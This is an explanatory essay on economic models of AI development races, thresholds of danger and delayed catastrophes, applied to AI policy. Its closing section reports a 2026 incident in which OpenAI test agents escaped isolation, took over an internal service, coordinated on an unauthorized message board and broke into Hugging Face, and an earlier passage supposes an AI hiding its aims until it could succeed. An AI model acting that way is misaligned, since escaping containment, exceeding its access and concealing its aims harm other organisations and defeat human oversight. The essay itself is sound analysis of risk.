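The planner in the running example weighs the whole benefit against the whole risk. If several companies share the stock instead, each gets an equal part of the present benefit of 40 and keeps any benefit it adds, but all of them lose everything if the total stock passes the danger level.

At a total of 50, one more unit raised the single planner's benefit by 2 percent and carried a risk of 2 percent, so the planner stopped there. A company that owns 25 of those 50 units gains 4 percent from one more, at the same risk of 2 percent, so it keeps going. If the companies all move once, at the same time, a company that ends up with q units of a total Q has an expected yearly benefit of

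q × (100 − Q)/60

It stops adding when q equals 100 − Q. With N equal companies, this happens at a total of

Q = 100N/(N + 1)

| Companies | Total stock | Risk of the move from 40 | Expected yearly benefit, all companies together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 17% | 41.7 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 44% | 37.0 |
| 3 | 75 | 58% | 31.3 |
| 10 | 90.9 | 85% | 13.8 |

Staying at 40 would have given the two companies 40 for certain, or 20 each, so even two companies do worse than if neither had moved. They could agree to stop at 50, with 25 units each and an expected benefit of 20.8 each. But a company that breaks the agreement and goes to 37.5 units raises its expected benefit to 23.4, while its partner's falls to 15.6. If both act on this reasoning, they end up with an expected benefit of 18.5 each, a result economists call a prisoner's dilemma.

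### How a threshold can help rivals stop

Diekert's reservoir also has N users, but they share their gains. A user who draws extra water has it alone for one year. If the extra amount proves safe, all the users divide it equally from then on. Put the running example's benefits into his game and let next year's benefits count 95 percent as much as this year's. Three users then go from 40 to about 55, at a risk of 25 percent, instead of to 75. Ten users go to about 66 instead of 91. (A single user goes to 51.6, slightly further than before, because in this game the users enjoy a year's water before any collapse.)

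Diekert identifies three influences on how much each user draws. Each user keeps the immediate gain from drawing more, while everyone shares the risk, and both of these push users to draw too much. But everyone also benefits from learning that a higher level is safe, which gives each user a reason to let others take the risk of finding out. In his worked example, the first two influences outweigh the third, and users draw more than a single owner would. The excess grows with the number of users.

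The threshold can still restrain the users. Suppose everyone knows that the danger level is 60 and two users draw 30 each. One of them could take everything that is left and have 70 this year, but nothing afterwards. That user would lose by doing so unless next year's benefits count for less than about 57 percent of this year's. Staying at 60 is therefore an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither user gains by changing course alone. A scramble in which both take as much as they can is also an equilibrium, because a user who expects the resource to collapse this year has no reason to save any of it.

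Diekert shows that the cautious equilibrium can still exist when nobody knows where the danger level is. The users expand at most once, as a single owner would. If they survive, each is content to stay at that level as long as the others do. In one of his cases, with ten users, caution is the better choice over a wide range of levels even for a user who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that all the others will grab.

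How far AI developers would overshoot depends partly on how long a lead lasts. If rivals match a new model within months, the developer that took the risk keeps the gain only briefly, and the incentive to go first is weak, as in the reservoir. If a lead brings lasting customers or helps the leader build its next model faster, the table above is a closer match.

### An experiment with 500 students

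Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how much uncertainty about a threshold a group can tolerate before cooperation fails. They recruited 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany, and put them in groups of ten. Each student could buy poker chips representing emissions cuts, up to ten at €0.10 each and another ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05, but if the group bought too few, each member lost €15.

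The groups differed only in what they knew about the required total. Some knew it was exactly 150 chips, while the rest knew that a computerized wheel would pick it at random from a range centered on 150, after everyone had chosen. Before buying, every student proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, but the pledges were not binding.

In theory, behavior should change sharply at a particular width of the range. Suppose nine students buy enough chips that the group will reach the top of the range if the tenth buys a full share. If the tenth student holds back one expensive chip, that saves €1 and loses €0.05, a net gain of €0.95. It also raises the chance of losing €15 by 1 divided by the width of the range. If the range is wider than 15/0.95, or 15.8 chips, each student does better by holding back, although the group would still do best to buy enough chips to be safe. In a narrower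 range, fear of the threshold is enough to make everyone contribute.

| Required number of chips | Width of the range | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | None | 18% |

The change came where theory predicted. With the range of 145 to 155, the six groups that were not certain to avoid catastrophe still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding it. With ranges of 20 and 30 chips, every group ended in catastrophe. With the widest range, one group lowered its chance of catastrophe by 7 percent, and the other nine did not lower theirs at all. Even there, if all ten students had bought all 20 of their chips, each would have lost only €1, compared with €15 if nobody bought any.

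The dividing line depends on the stakes, so the result is less discouraging than it looks, even though nobody can locate AI's danger level nearly as precisely as 145 to 155. If each student had stood to lose €150, the line would have been at 158 chips, and all five ranges would have been on the good side of it. The students also had to pay to avoid the catastrophe, and they chose only once. Diekert's users avoid it by staying where they are, and he finds that the sharp contrast between a known and an unknown threshold disappears when people can stay put year after year. AI developers are like Diekert's users if the danger level is fixed. If it is falling, they have to give something up to stay safe, which makes them more like the students.

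### When only the highest level counts

Carbon dioxide from every country goes into the same air, so the danger depends on the total. With AI, the danger may depend mainly on the most capable system. If one lab's best system scores 60 on some measure of capability and another's scores 50, the frontier is at 60, not 110.

Suppose two labs start at a capability of 40, each lab's yearly benefit equals its own capability, and the danger level applies to whichever lab's capability is higher. If both are at 50, a lab that adds one more point raises its benefit by 2 percent and takes a 2 percent risk of reaching the danger level. The single planner faces the same trade-off at 50. Neither lab has a reason to go further, so the overshoot in the table disappears. The overshoot returns if labs also benefit from being ahead. If each point of lead is worth as much as a point of capability, the labs stop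 at 66.7, as two companies sharing a stock would. If a point of lead is worth twice as much, they stop at 75.

Any company that holds back makes everyone a little safer when the danger depends on a total, but when it depends on the maximum, a lab that stops at 50 while its rival goes to 80 hasn't lowered the risk. If the danger level is sharp and fixed, the lab may as well catch up, because matching its rival adds no further danger. So two labs that would both prefer to stop at 50 can end up at 80 because each expects the other to go there.

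AI probably combines the two patterns. Discovering a dangerous capability depends on the leading developer, but more people can misuse it as other developers catch up, and every lab that trains a powerful system can have its own accident. Economists studying AI races have modeled both.

### Racing and pacing

Fudenberg and Koh use the maximum. In their two-firm model, the safety threshold rises steadily at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. While the frontier is at or below this threshold, there is no danger. Above it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits arrives at a hazard rate λ, which may grow with the distance. Firm 1's yearly profit is

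exp(αA₁ − βA₂)

where A₁ and A₂ are the two capabilities. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, its rival's progress lowers it at rate β, and α is larger than β.

*Racing* means always going at top speed. *Pacing* means that firms level with each other at the safety threshold advance only as fast as safety does. If the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, the outcome depends on two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

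For example, suppose a year of racing raises a firm's own profit by 20 percent and lowers its rival's by 10 percent, and safety advances at half of racing speed. The cutoffs are then 5 and 10 percent a year:

| Yearly hazard above the safety threshold | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing |
| 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 10% | Pacing |

If both firms race, their profits grow by about 10 percent a year until a disaster occurs, compared with 5 percent a year without risk if both pace. When the yearly risk of disaster from racing is below 5 percent, the firms value the extra growth more than the safety, and either can get that growth by racing, whatever the other does. At a risk of 4 percent a year, disaster is more likely than not within eighteen years, but the firms would still race because they count only their own lost profits and not anyone else's losses.

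Between 5 and 10 percent, both firms would rather pace, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing expects about 1.5 percent less profit than if it had raced, so it keeps racing. The firms can still sustain pacing if each expects the other to pace, for instance because any departure would set off a permanent race. Below 5 percent, this threat doesn't work because both firms prefer a permanent race.

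If the hazard is above 10 percent, a leader at the safety threshold gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because it gives up 10 percent growth in its profit to avoid a larger hazard. Slowing down reduces the hazard only when the leader does it, because the leader alone sets the frontier. A follower that slowed down would fall further behind without making anyone safer.

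If safety advanced at 80 percent of racing speed instead of 50 percent, pacing firms would give up less growth, so both cutoffs would fall, to 2 and 4 percent. A hazard of 5 percent, which previously only just allowed pacing, would then rule out permanent racing.

### Models that rivals cannot see

All this assumes that each firm immediately sees how capable its rival is, but in practice labs have unreleased models. In another version of the game, Fudenberg and Koh hide each firm's progress for a fixed time, until the firm releases its model. A firm can then race in secret while its rival is still pacing. In the example above, if the rival takes a year to find out, the first firm gains a lead equal to half a year of racing. It keeps this lead for good, because the rival can't go faster than top speed.

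When the danger is greater, firms can sustain pacing despite longer delays before models become known. In the example, with future profits discounted at 15 percent a year, pacing at a hazard of 5.5 percent lasts only if models become known within about a year. The limit is about two years at 6 percent and almost five at 7 percent. At 10 percent or more, firms can sustain pacing however long the delay.

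Labs that want to pace therefore have a selfish reason to let others see their unreleased work. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators, such as METR staff, inside the labs. Their game probably understates the harm of secrecy, because it assumes that a hidden model creates neither profit nor risk until its release. A real lab can use an unreleased model to speed up its research, and that model can do harm before anyone outside knows it exists.

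### Why three labs take 18 months and not 69

Gan instead adds up the danger from every lab. Capability follows the law of motion described earlier, and safety knowledge builds up alongside it, as in Gan's related model of risk ceilings. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to devote to capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three have at stake. Otherwise, one lab wins a commercial prize, and a lab improves its odds by arriving early. A lab a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning.

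The three labs reach the top of the scale, AI that surpasses human scientists, in 18 months when they race. Under a common rule that sets one research share for all of them and maximizes their combined payoff, they take 69 months. To explain the gap, Gan works out what would persuade a lab to arrive one month later. The extra month gives safety knowledge more time to build up, which lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly hazard rates added up over the whole period). A lab accepts the delay only if the reduction is large enough. With N labs, a racing lab requires a reduction of at least

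Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. In the main case, r is 0.25 percent, κ is 0.075 and π is one half, so the requirement is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. The common rule requires only r, or 0.25 percent, because if all the labs arrive a month later, none of them loses its place.

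| | Required reduction in hazard per month of delay | Compute spent on capability research | Months taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race for the prize | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Labs race, but each counts all the risk it creates | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

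The race differs from the common rule in that the prize rewards speed and each lab counts only a third of the risk its own speed creates. These two causes reinforce each other, because a lab that counts a third of the risk gives every gain from speed, including better odds of winning the prize, three times as much weight relative to that risk. The share of the gap in the chance of catastrophe that is due to the prize therefore depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the prize's reward for speed closes 91 percent of the gap if done first and 39 percent if done second, for an average of 65 percent.

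These figures depend heavily on Gan's inputs. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of labs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half of their compute on capability research, and sets κ to produce that result. The model therefore shows that if labs race this fast in a world this dangerous, impatience and shared risk are too weak to explain it. Gan attributes the rest of the racing to the prize, but the model can't show that labs race for one.

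With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the prize's average share of the blame falls to 44 percent. No value of κ makes labs race at the assumed speed if that chance is below about 11.8 percent or if the whole period lasts less than about 13 months. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk from AI at 5 to 10 percent. He argues that the risk in his model should be higher because it is conditional on a full-speed advance. That is fair, but the decomposition then describes a more dangerous world than most of the surveyed researchers expect.

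It is also hard to imagine a policy that achieves the 69 months, because labs would have to spend less than a thousandth of their compute on capability research for years while their stock of chips keeps doubling. If a common rule can delay the finish by only 12 months, the best such rule has labs spend 7.7 percent of their compute on capability research and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent.

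### The number of labs

In Gan's model, the race speeds up as more labs join, each bringing its own compute. Two labs devote 11 percent of their compute to capability research and finish in about 28 months, with a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Four labs devote 95 percent, the most the model allows, and finish in under 15 months, with an 81 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan assumes that, at a given pace, total danger doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, labs may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case he calculates, from one lab to five.

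Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people.) In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom. If more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed.

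They also find that above a critical number of firms, a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose three labs are racing, success is worth 10 to the winner, and there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster that costs every lab 100. Even a lab certain to win would expect to lose 12. But a lab that quits without changing the risk expects to lose 20, while one that stays in expects to lose only 17.3, because it has a one-in-three chance of the prize if there is no disaster. Quitting is the better choice only if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than about 2.7 percentage points.

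Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend part of them on safety, so limiting compute could make it less safe. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A cautious public project could also help by encouraging private firms to slow down. But having fewer competitors also gives the remaining firms more power and profit, and Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of government intervention already suspect that it protects the leading firms.

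The two models differ more on what one lab can achieve alone. According to UChicago Harris, if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well. In Gan's main case, when one lab cuts its research share from 50 to 0.06 percent, its two rivals slow only to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction expected if all three labs had to make the same cut. With a smaller prize, rivals may even speed up in response to a little restraint.

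In Gan's model, labs would stop racing if they all shared their findings on capabilities immediately. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance all the labs and raise the danger at all of them, so each would choose the same pace as under the common rule. This holds only if publication is complete and immediate, and the model leaves out foreign rivals. It also considers only the danger from misaligned AI, but open publication makes misuse easier. Open publication could therefore slow the frontier while lowering the capability level at which AI becomes dangerous.

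### An accord that leaves speed alone

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord followed reports by OpenAI and Anthropic that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. The signatories agreed to four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team makes sure the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor checks it, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies also promised to work to prevent their AI from hacking or accessing systems "in unintended ways".

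Trump compared the one-page document to a constitution and called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The document is voluntary and has no penalties, though it mentions that laws or regulations may follow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

Gan points out that the accord contains nothing about how fast labs develop AI, and concludes that it would not slow the race in his model. Each lab still chooses its own research share and gains as much as before from speeding up. The audits could still reduce risk by making labs take more care. If every lab raised the share of compute it uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. But the labs would race faster, putting all their remaining compute into capability research. With the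 same share of compute used for safety and a common rule on speed, the chance would be about 4 percent. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding, but each lab would still choose its own speed.

The outside auditors might matter more in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where secrecy makes pacing harder. An auditor who sees unreleased models could shorten the time a lab can race unnoticed. But this helps only if the lab's rivals find out, and the accord does not require anyone to publish the audit results. The accord does have the companies meet regularly to agree on safety standards. If they also learned reliably about each other's unreleased models at those meetings, pacing would become easier to sustain, although none of them has promised in the accord to pace.

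### Rivals who share the loss

The main reason to hope that rivals will hold back without a controller is that everyone in these models loses from a catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh take this idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1960 that rivals with a common interest in avoiding a bad outcome can restrain each other. The firms in their model lose only future profits in a catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh add that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about some of the harm to society.

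The running example shows how strong this effect could be. Three companies sharing a stock of 40 get 13.3 a year each, and acting separately they go to 75. If each would also lose something worth a further 20 a year in a catastrophe, such as the health and safety of its owners, they would stop at 60. With a further loss of 33, they would stop at 50, and with one of about 47 they would not move at all. This requires the people in charge to believe that the loss would reach them personally, but it does not require an agreement or a regulator.

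In *The Suicide Region*, Tan argues against relying on this. Standard investment theory predicts that people delay a step when its consequences are very uncertain, yet the United States and China are accelerating AI investment while acknowledging that it could end in a global catastrophe. Tan's explanation is that a catastrophe that hit both rivals would not change their position relative to each other. If the other side will go ahead anyway, a country faces the risk of disaster whether or not it races, and its choice affects only whether it can win the prize.

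The risk drops out of a rival's decision completely only if that decision has no effect on the risk. A follower's decision has no effect if its restraint would leave the frontier where it was. But a leader can slow the frontier by slowing down, and each lab in Gan's model creates a third of the total danger, so their choices do affect the risk. A shared loss should therefore restrain leaders more than followers, and a few large labs more than many small ones.

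It also restrains people only as much as they believe in it. Suppose three labs at 40 agree that a catastrophe would harm each of them by a further 20 a year. One thinks the danger level is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 100, another between 40 and 140, and the third between 40 and 180. If each lab's benefit equals its capability, they would stop at 40, 60 and 80 respectively. The frontier therefore goes to 80, which the most worried lab believes has a two-in-three chance of causing a catastrophe.

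## Crossings that nobody sees at the time

When the society in the running example moves from 40 to 50, it finds out at once whether it has gone too far. Such quick feedback is plausible for Diekert's reservoir, where the users would soon taste the salt, but not for an ice sheet. Liski and Salanié note that warming may have pushed Greenland past its critical point in the 1970s, or may do so in the near future. Nobody can tell which, because the melting lags far behind the warming. Similarly, when people break up a habitat, they can doom species that will take decades or centuries to die out, which biologists call an "extinction debt".

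AI could involve similar delays. A developer may not know everything its model can do, outsiders may not know the model exists, and an attacker may need a year to prepare. If so, the world's survival so far at a given level of capability is weaker evidence of safety than it would be under the simple threshold model.

In Liski and Salanié's model, the catastrophe follows the crossing after a random delay, and the planner sees only the catastrophe. They compare the planner to a skater on thinning ice, with the first crack as the crossing. A skater who turns back at the crack will at least be nearer the shore when the ice gives way, but the planner gets no such warning.

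### The legacy of past moves

Liski and Salanié define the *legacy* as the probability that past actions have already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Suppose a move has probability p of crossing the danger level. If it does, the catastrophe arrives at a constant rate r, so the average delay is 1/r and the probability that it has not happened by time t after the crossing is e^(−rt).

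A planner who has seen nothing by time t is in one of two situations. Either the move crossed the danger level and the catastrophe is still to come, which had a probability of p × e^(−rt), or the move was safe, which had a probability of 1 − p. The legacy is the first probability as a share of the two together:

legacy = p e^(−rt) / (p e^(−rt) + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 20 percent and the average delay is 12 months. Out of 100 societies that make this move, 20 cross the danger level. A year later, about 12.6 of those have had their catastrophe and 7.4 have yet to have it. The other 80 were never in danger. The legacy is therefore 7.4 out of 87.4 quiet societies, or 8.4 percent. After a second quiet year it is 3.3 percent. In the simple model, it would have been zero from the first day.

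How much a quiet period reassures the planner depends on the usual delay. The move from 40 to 50 had a one-in-six chance of crossing the danger level:

| Average delay | Legacy after 1 quiet year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 1 year | 6.9% | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| 5 years | 14.1% | 11.8% | 6.9% |
| 20 years | 16.0% | 15.3% | 13.5% |

If the society raises the stock gradually, the delay is counted separately for each small increase. Going from 40 to 50 at 4 points a year takes two and a half years. With an average delay of five years, a society that has just reached 50 without a catastrophe has a legacy of 13.6 percent. A society that rose at the same rate and then spent ten years at 50 without a catastrophe has a legacy of 2.1 percent. The simple model treats the two alike because both have survived 50.

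Liski and Salanié acknowledge that they assume a constant rate for convenience, and AI could easily violate that assumption. If a dangerous project takes at least two years to complete, a quiet first year gives no evidence about whether a catastrophe is coming. Planners may also be unsure of the average delay. Suppose again that p is 20 percent, but that the average delay is equally likely to be one year or ten. After five quiet years the legacy is still 7.1 percent, compared with 0.2 percent for a planner who knows that the average is one year. Five quiet years mostly rule out a catastrophe with the one-year average delay, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from the ten-year case.

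A legacy of zero gives the unknown-threshold model, and a legacy of one gives the hazard-rate model. For values in between, the chance of catastrophe in the next short period is r times the legacy, even if the planner never raises the stock again.

### Living on borrowed time

Delay doesn't necessarily make a planner more careful. *Tipping points, delays, and the control of catastrophes* (Liski and Salanié, 2019), an earlier version of the theory, notes that a delayed catastrophe leaves the planner "borrowed time" to enjoy the benefits. A planner who discounts the future therefore minds the catastrophe less.

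In the running example, suppose the planner discounts at 5 percent a year and the stock can't exceed 100. A catastrophe that arrives at rate r then counts for only r/(r + 0.05) as much as an immediate one. With an average delay of five years, r is 0.2 and the weight is 0.8. The planner at 40 makes one move, to the level that maximizes Q × (1 − 0.8 × (Q − 40)/60):

| Average delay | Weight on the catastrophe | Best level | Chance that the move triggers it |
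|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50 | 17% |
| 1 year | 0.95 | 51.5 | 19% |
| 5 years | 0.8 | 57.5 | 29% |
| 10 years | 0.67 | 65 | 42% |
| 20 years | 0.5 | 80 | 67% |

In the last row, the planner accepts a two-in-three chance of eventual ruin because ruin is, on average, twenty years away. Someone who thinks people alive then matter as much as people today would reject the discounting and stop close to 50, whatever the delay.

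### Two targets

A planner who inherits a legacy faces a harder problem. It could make sense to assume that the catastrophe is coming and prepare for it, or to assume that it isn't and try not to cause one. Liski and Salanié show that the right policy depends on two target levels. Q^E is the level at which a planner who knew that nothing had gone wrong so far would stop experimenting. Q^D is the level that a planner who knew a catastrophe was on its way would aim for.

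Their first theorem covers the case where the stock starts below both targets and Q^D is higher than Q^E, which happens when lowering the stock would do little to soften the catastrophe. The planner then raises the stock steadily and stops between the two targets. The final stock is higher when the legacy at the stopping point is higher, because the planner has less reason to give up benefits in the meantime if disaster is probably coming anyway and they can do little about it.

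The running example fits this case because a catastrophe ends all benefits, whatever the stock is when it arrives. With an average delay of five years, Q^E is 55.6 and Q^D is 100. A planner who starts at 40 with no legacy raises the stock to 57.5, as in the table. The planner raises it to 59.4 with a legacy of 20 percent, to 65 with 50 percent, and to 87.5 with 80 percent. Above 85 percent, the planner raises it to 100, which makes the catastrophe certain. Liski and Salanié find a similar tipping point in a model of carbon budgets, where the planner burns carbon without limit if the legacy is above a critical value.

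The second theorem covers the opposite case, in which the damage depends strongly on how high the stock is when the catastrophe arrives. Q^D is then lower than Q^E. If the legacy is high enough, the planner may first lower the stock to limit the damage if the catastrophe comes. As years pass without a catastrophe, the legacy shrinks and the planner raises the stock again. As long as the planner never finds it worthwhile to make the catastrophe certain, the stock ends up at Q^E or at the highest level already reached, whichever is higher. A higher legacy makes the initial reduction larger or longer but doesn't change the final level.

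In the example, suppose that a catastrophe also causes a loss of 20 units for every unit of stock in place when it arrives. A unit of stock yields 1 a year. With an average delay of five years, the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.2 times the legacy, so the expected yearly loss from holding that unit is 4 times the legacy. The unit is worth holding only if the legacy is below 25 percent. A society at 50 with a legacy of 40 percent should shut down as much as it can for about three and a half years and then go back to 50. With a legacy of 80 percent, it should wait more than twelve years.

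Liski and Salanié illustrate both theorems with a pandemic, where the stock is the number of infected people and the catastrophe is a collapse of the health system. A planner who puts more weight on the economy lets infections rise, and lets them rise further when the legacy is higher. A planner who puts more weight on lives starts with a complete lockdown and relaxes it gradually if the health system holds. Liski and Salanié suggest that different beliefs about the legacy might explain why Sweden was lenient in 2020 while Finland and Norway were strict, although the three countries had similar values and hospitals. Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, argued that strict lockdowns would only postpone the inevitable. Liski and Salanié's explanation is an interpretation after the fact, and the model could fit other policies just as easily.

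For AI, what follows from believing that a dangerous capability is already out there depends on which theorem applies. The belief is a good argument for going faster only if nothing can reduce the harm. If the harm depends on how many people can access a model, or on how many critical systems run on it, the belief is an argument for pulling back for a while. But pulling back is no longer possible once people have downloaded the model's weights.

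### Survival as good news

Guillouet and Martimort (2024), in *Acting in the Darkness*, study a similar model in which crossing the tipping point raises the probability of a catastrophe and the planner doesn't see the crossing. In the newest version (Guillouet and Martimort 2026), the arrival rate is zero before the tipping point and a positive constant after it, so the legacy formula is the same. But the stock of past actions can never fall, so the planner can only slow down, not retreat early.

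In one of their cases, there is a 90 percent probability that the planner has already crossed the tipping point; otherwise, it lies ahead at a stock of 10. Once it is crossed, the catastrophe arrives after one year on average (taking the model's unit of time as a year). A planner who ignored the future would add 2 units a year. One who knew that the tipping point was still ahead would start at about 0.6 a year and slow down from there. The uncertain planner starts at about 1.85, since there is probably little left to protect, but after about five years without a catastrophe is adding less per year than the planner who knew. By then, the probability that the tipping point has been crossed has fallen from 90 to about 6 percent.

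People often treat a quiet period as a reason to relax. Here it does the reverse, because each quiet year makes it more likely that there is still something to lose. Guillouet and Martimort call this a *pseudo-learning effect*. It operates alongside the planner's ordinary reluctance to do something irreversible. (A third effect pushes the other way near the end, when the planner has almost run out of places where the tipping point could still be.)

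A planner who sees only today's stock can't calculate the legacy, because the calculation requires knowing *when* the stock reached each level. In the 2024 version, Guillouet and Martimort connect this problem to the precautionary principle, the rule that people should act cautiously until they know the consequences of their actions. In *Institutional Design for Environmental Acts* (2026), they model decision-makers who see the current stock but hold biased beliefs about the danger, and find that a cap on early actions can leave society better off.

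An AI regulator could easily be in this position. Suppose a lab announces a model at 50. The regulator already has a year of evidence if the lab has been using the model heavily for a year, but almost none if the lab finished it last week. The announcement may look the same in both cases, so a regulator needs the dates of training and first internal use as well as the test scores.

### A noisy alarm

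Planners usually have some evidence of a crossing before a catastrophe. *Climate risks, tipping points and emission reduction* (Tankov and De Angelis, 2025) models a society that can detect the crossing of a climate tipping point only through noisy measurements. People are reluctant to cut emissions before the tipping point and want to avoid the physical risks after it. In the model, the best policy alternates between strong and weak measures as the perceived likelihood of a crossing changes.

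Suppose, for example, that an alarm sounds in 80 percent of months after a crossing and in 20 percent of months without one, and that the planner initially puts the chance of a crossing at 20 percent. One alarm raises this to 50 percent, and a following month without an alarm brings it back to 20 percent. If the planner takes strong measures whenever the chance is above one in three, the policy will switch on and then off again within two months, although nothing in the world has changed. The planner is using the evidence correctly, though an outsider might suspect indecision or political pressure.

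### Where the delay comes from in AI

Developers sometimes discover what a model can do only after releasing it. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. At the end of July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's researchers had used the model to find better attacks on two cryptographic algorithms. One attack significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other works on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack currently affects any system in use, but anyone who assessed the model in April without knowing of this ability would have underestimated it.

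Late discovery of a dangerous ability also makes the months without a catastrophe before the discovery less informative. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of making a catastrophe possible, and the catastrophe would take 12 months on average once people knew how to use the ability. If they learn this six months after the release, only the second half of the first year counts as evidence. After a year without a catastrophe, the probability that the model has made one possible is then 13.2 percent, compared with 8.4 percent if people had known how to use the ability from the start.

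A second delay arises because labs use models they have not released. When the public estimates its legacy, it should therefore include a guess about models it has never heard of.

Many kinds of harm also require someone willing to cause them, so the arrival rate r depends on how many people try and how often they succeed. In August 2026, after several breaches involving advanced AI models, the signatories of an open letter predicted that people would use AI for more, and more complicated, cyberattacks in the coming months (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If ten capable groups a year attempt a catastrophic attack and each has a 10 percent chance of success, r is 1 and the average delay is about a year. If the developer restricts access so that only one group a year can try, r is 0.1 and the average delay is ten years.

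Restricting access makes the world safer, but it makes a quiet year less informative, because the restrictions themselves help keep the year quiet. If p is 20 percent, a quiet year lowers the legacy to 8.4 percent under open access but only to 18.4 percent under restricted access. A developer who treats a quiet year under restricted access as proof of safety and opens the model to everyone raises the next year's risk from about 1.8 to 11.7 percent.

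The delay between a crossing and its visible harm is hardest to deal with when it is deliberate. A spy agency that can read its rivals' messages has good reason to keep that secret. An AI system that hid its aims until it was likely to succeed would also show no sign of danger before then. Suppose a planner starts with a legacy of 20 percent, meaning a 20 percent probability that a crossing has already happened. If half of all crossings lead to harm that stays hidden indefinitely, waiting can never bring that probability below about 11 percent.

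### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several models, including a research model that it never intended to release. The tests were supposed to run in isolation from the internet. Instead, AI agents running on these models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, which the company published in August, contains a detailed chronology:

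| Date | Event | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in training reach the internet without permission | Around this time, one OpenAI team notices some of the activity |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert | Staff trace it to a hacking test and decide not to stop the test |
| July 5 | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service | OpenAI takes the service offline and resumes testing on July 7 |
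| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI doesn't know |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses a break-in | The public knows of the attack but not its source |
| July 19 to 20 | Another alert leads OpenAI to the connection | OpenAI and Hugging Face know |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were involved | The public knows |

Hugging Face saw the harm from the attack before OpenAI knew that its own models had caused it. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate.

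The scale of the attack took longer to emerge. Two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. They reported on August 26, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they were not supposed to have. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Until then, people had believed one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

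Even this picture is incomplete, because Wijk and colleagues looked mainly at the week from July 7 to July 13. They did not cover the earlier incidents in training or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also redact information that wasn't public, although Wijk and colleagues say they noted every redaction important to their conclusions.

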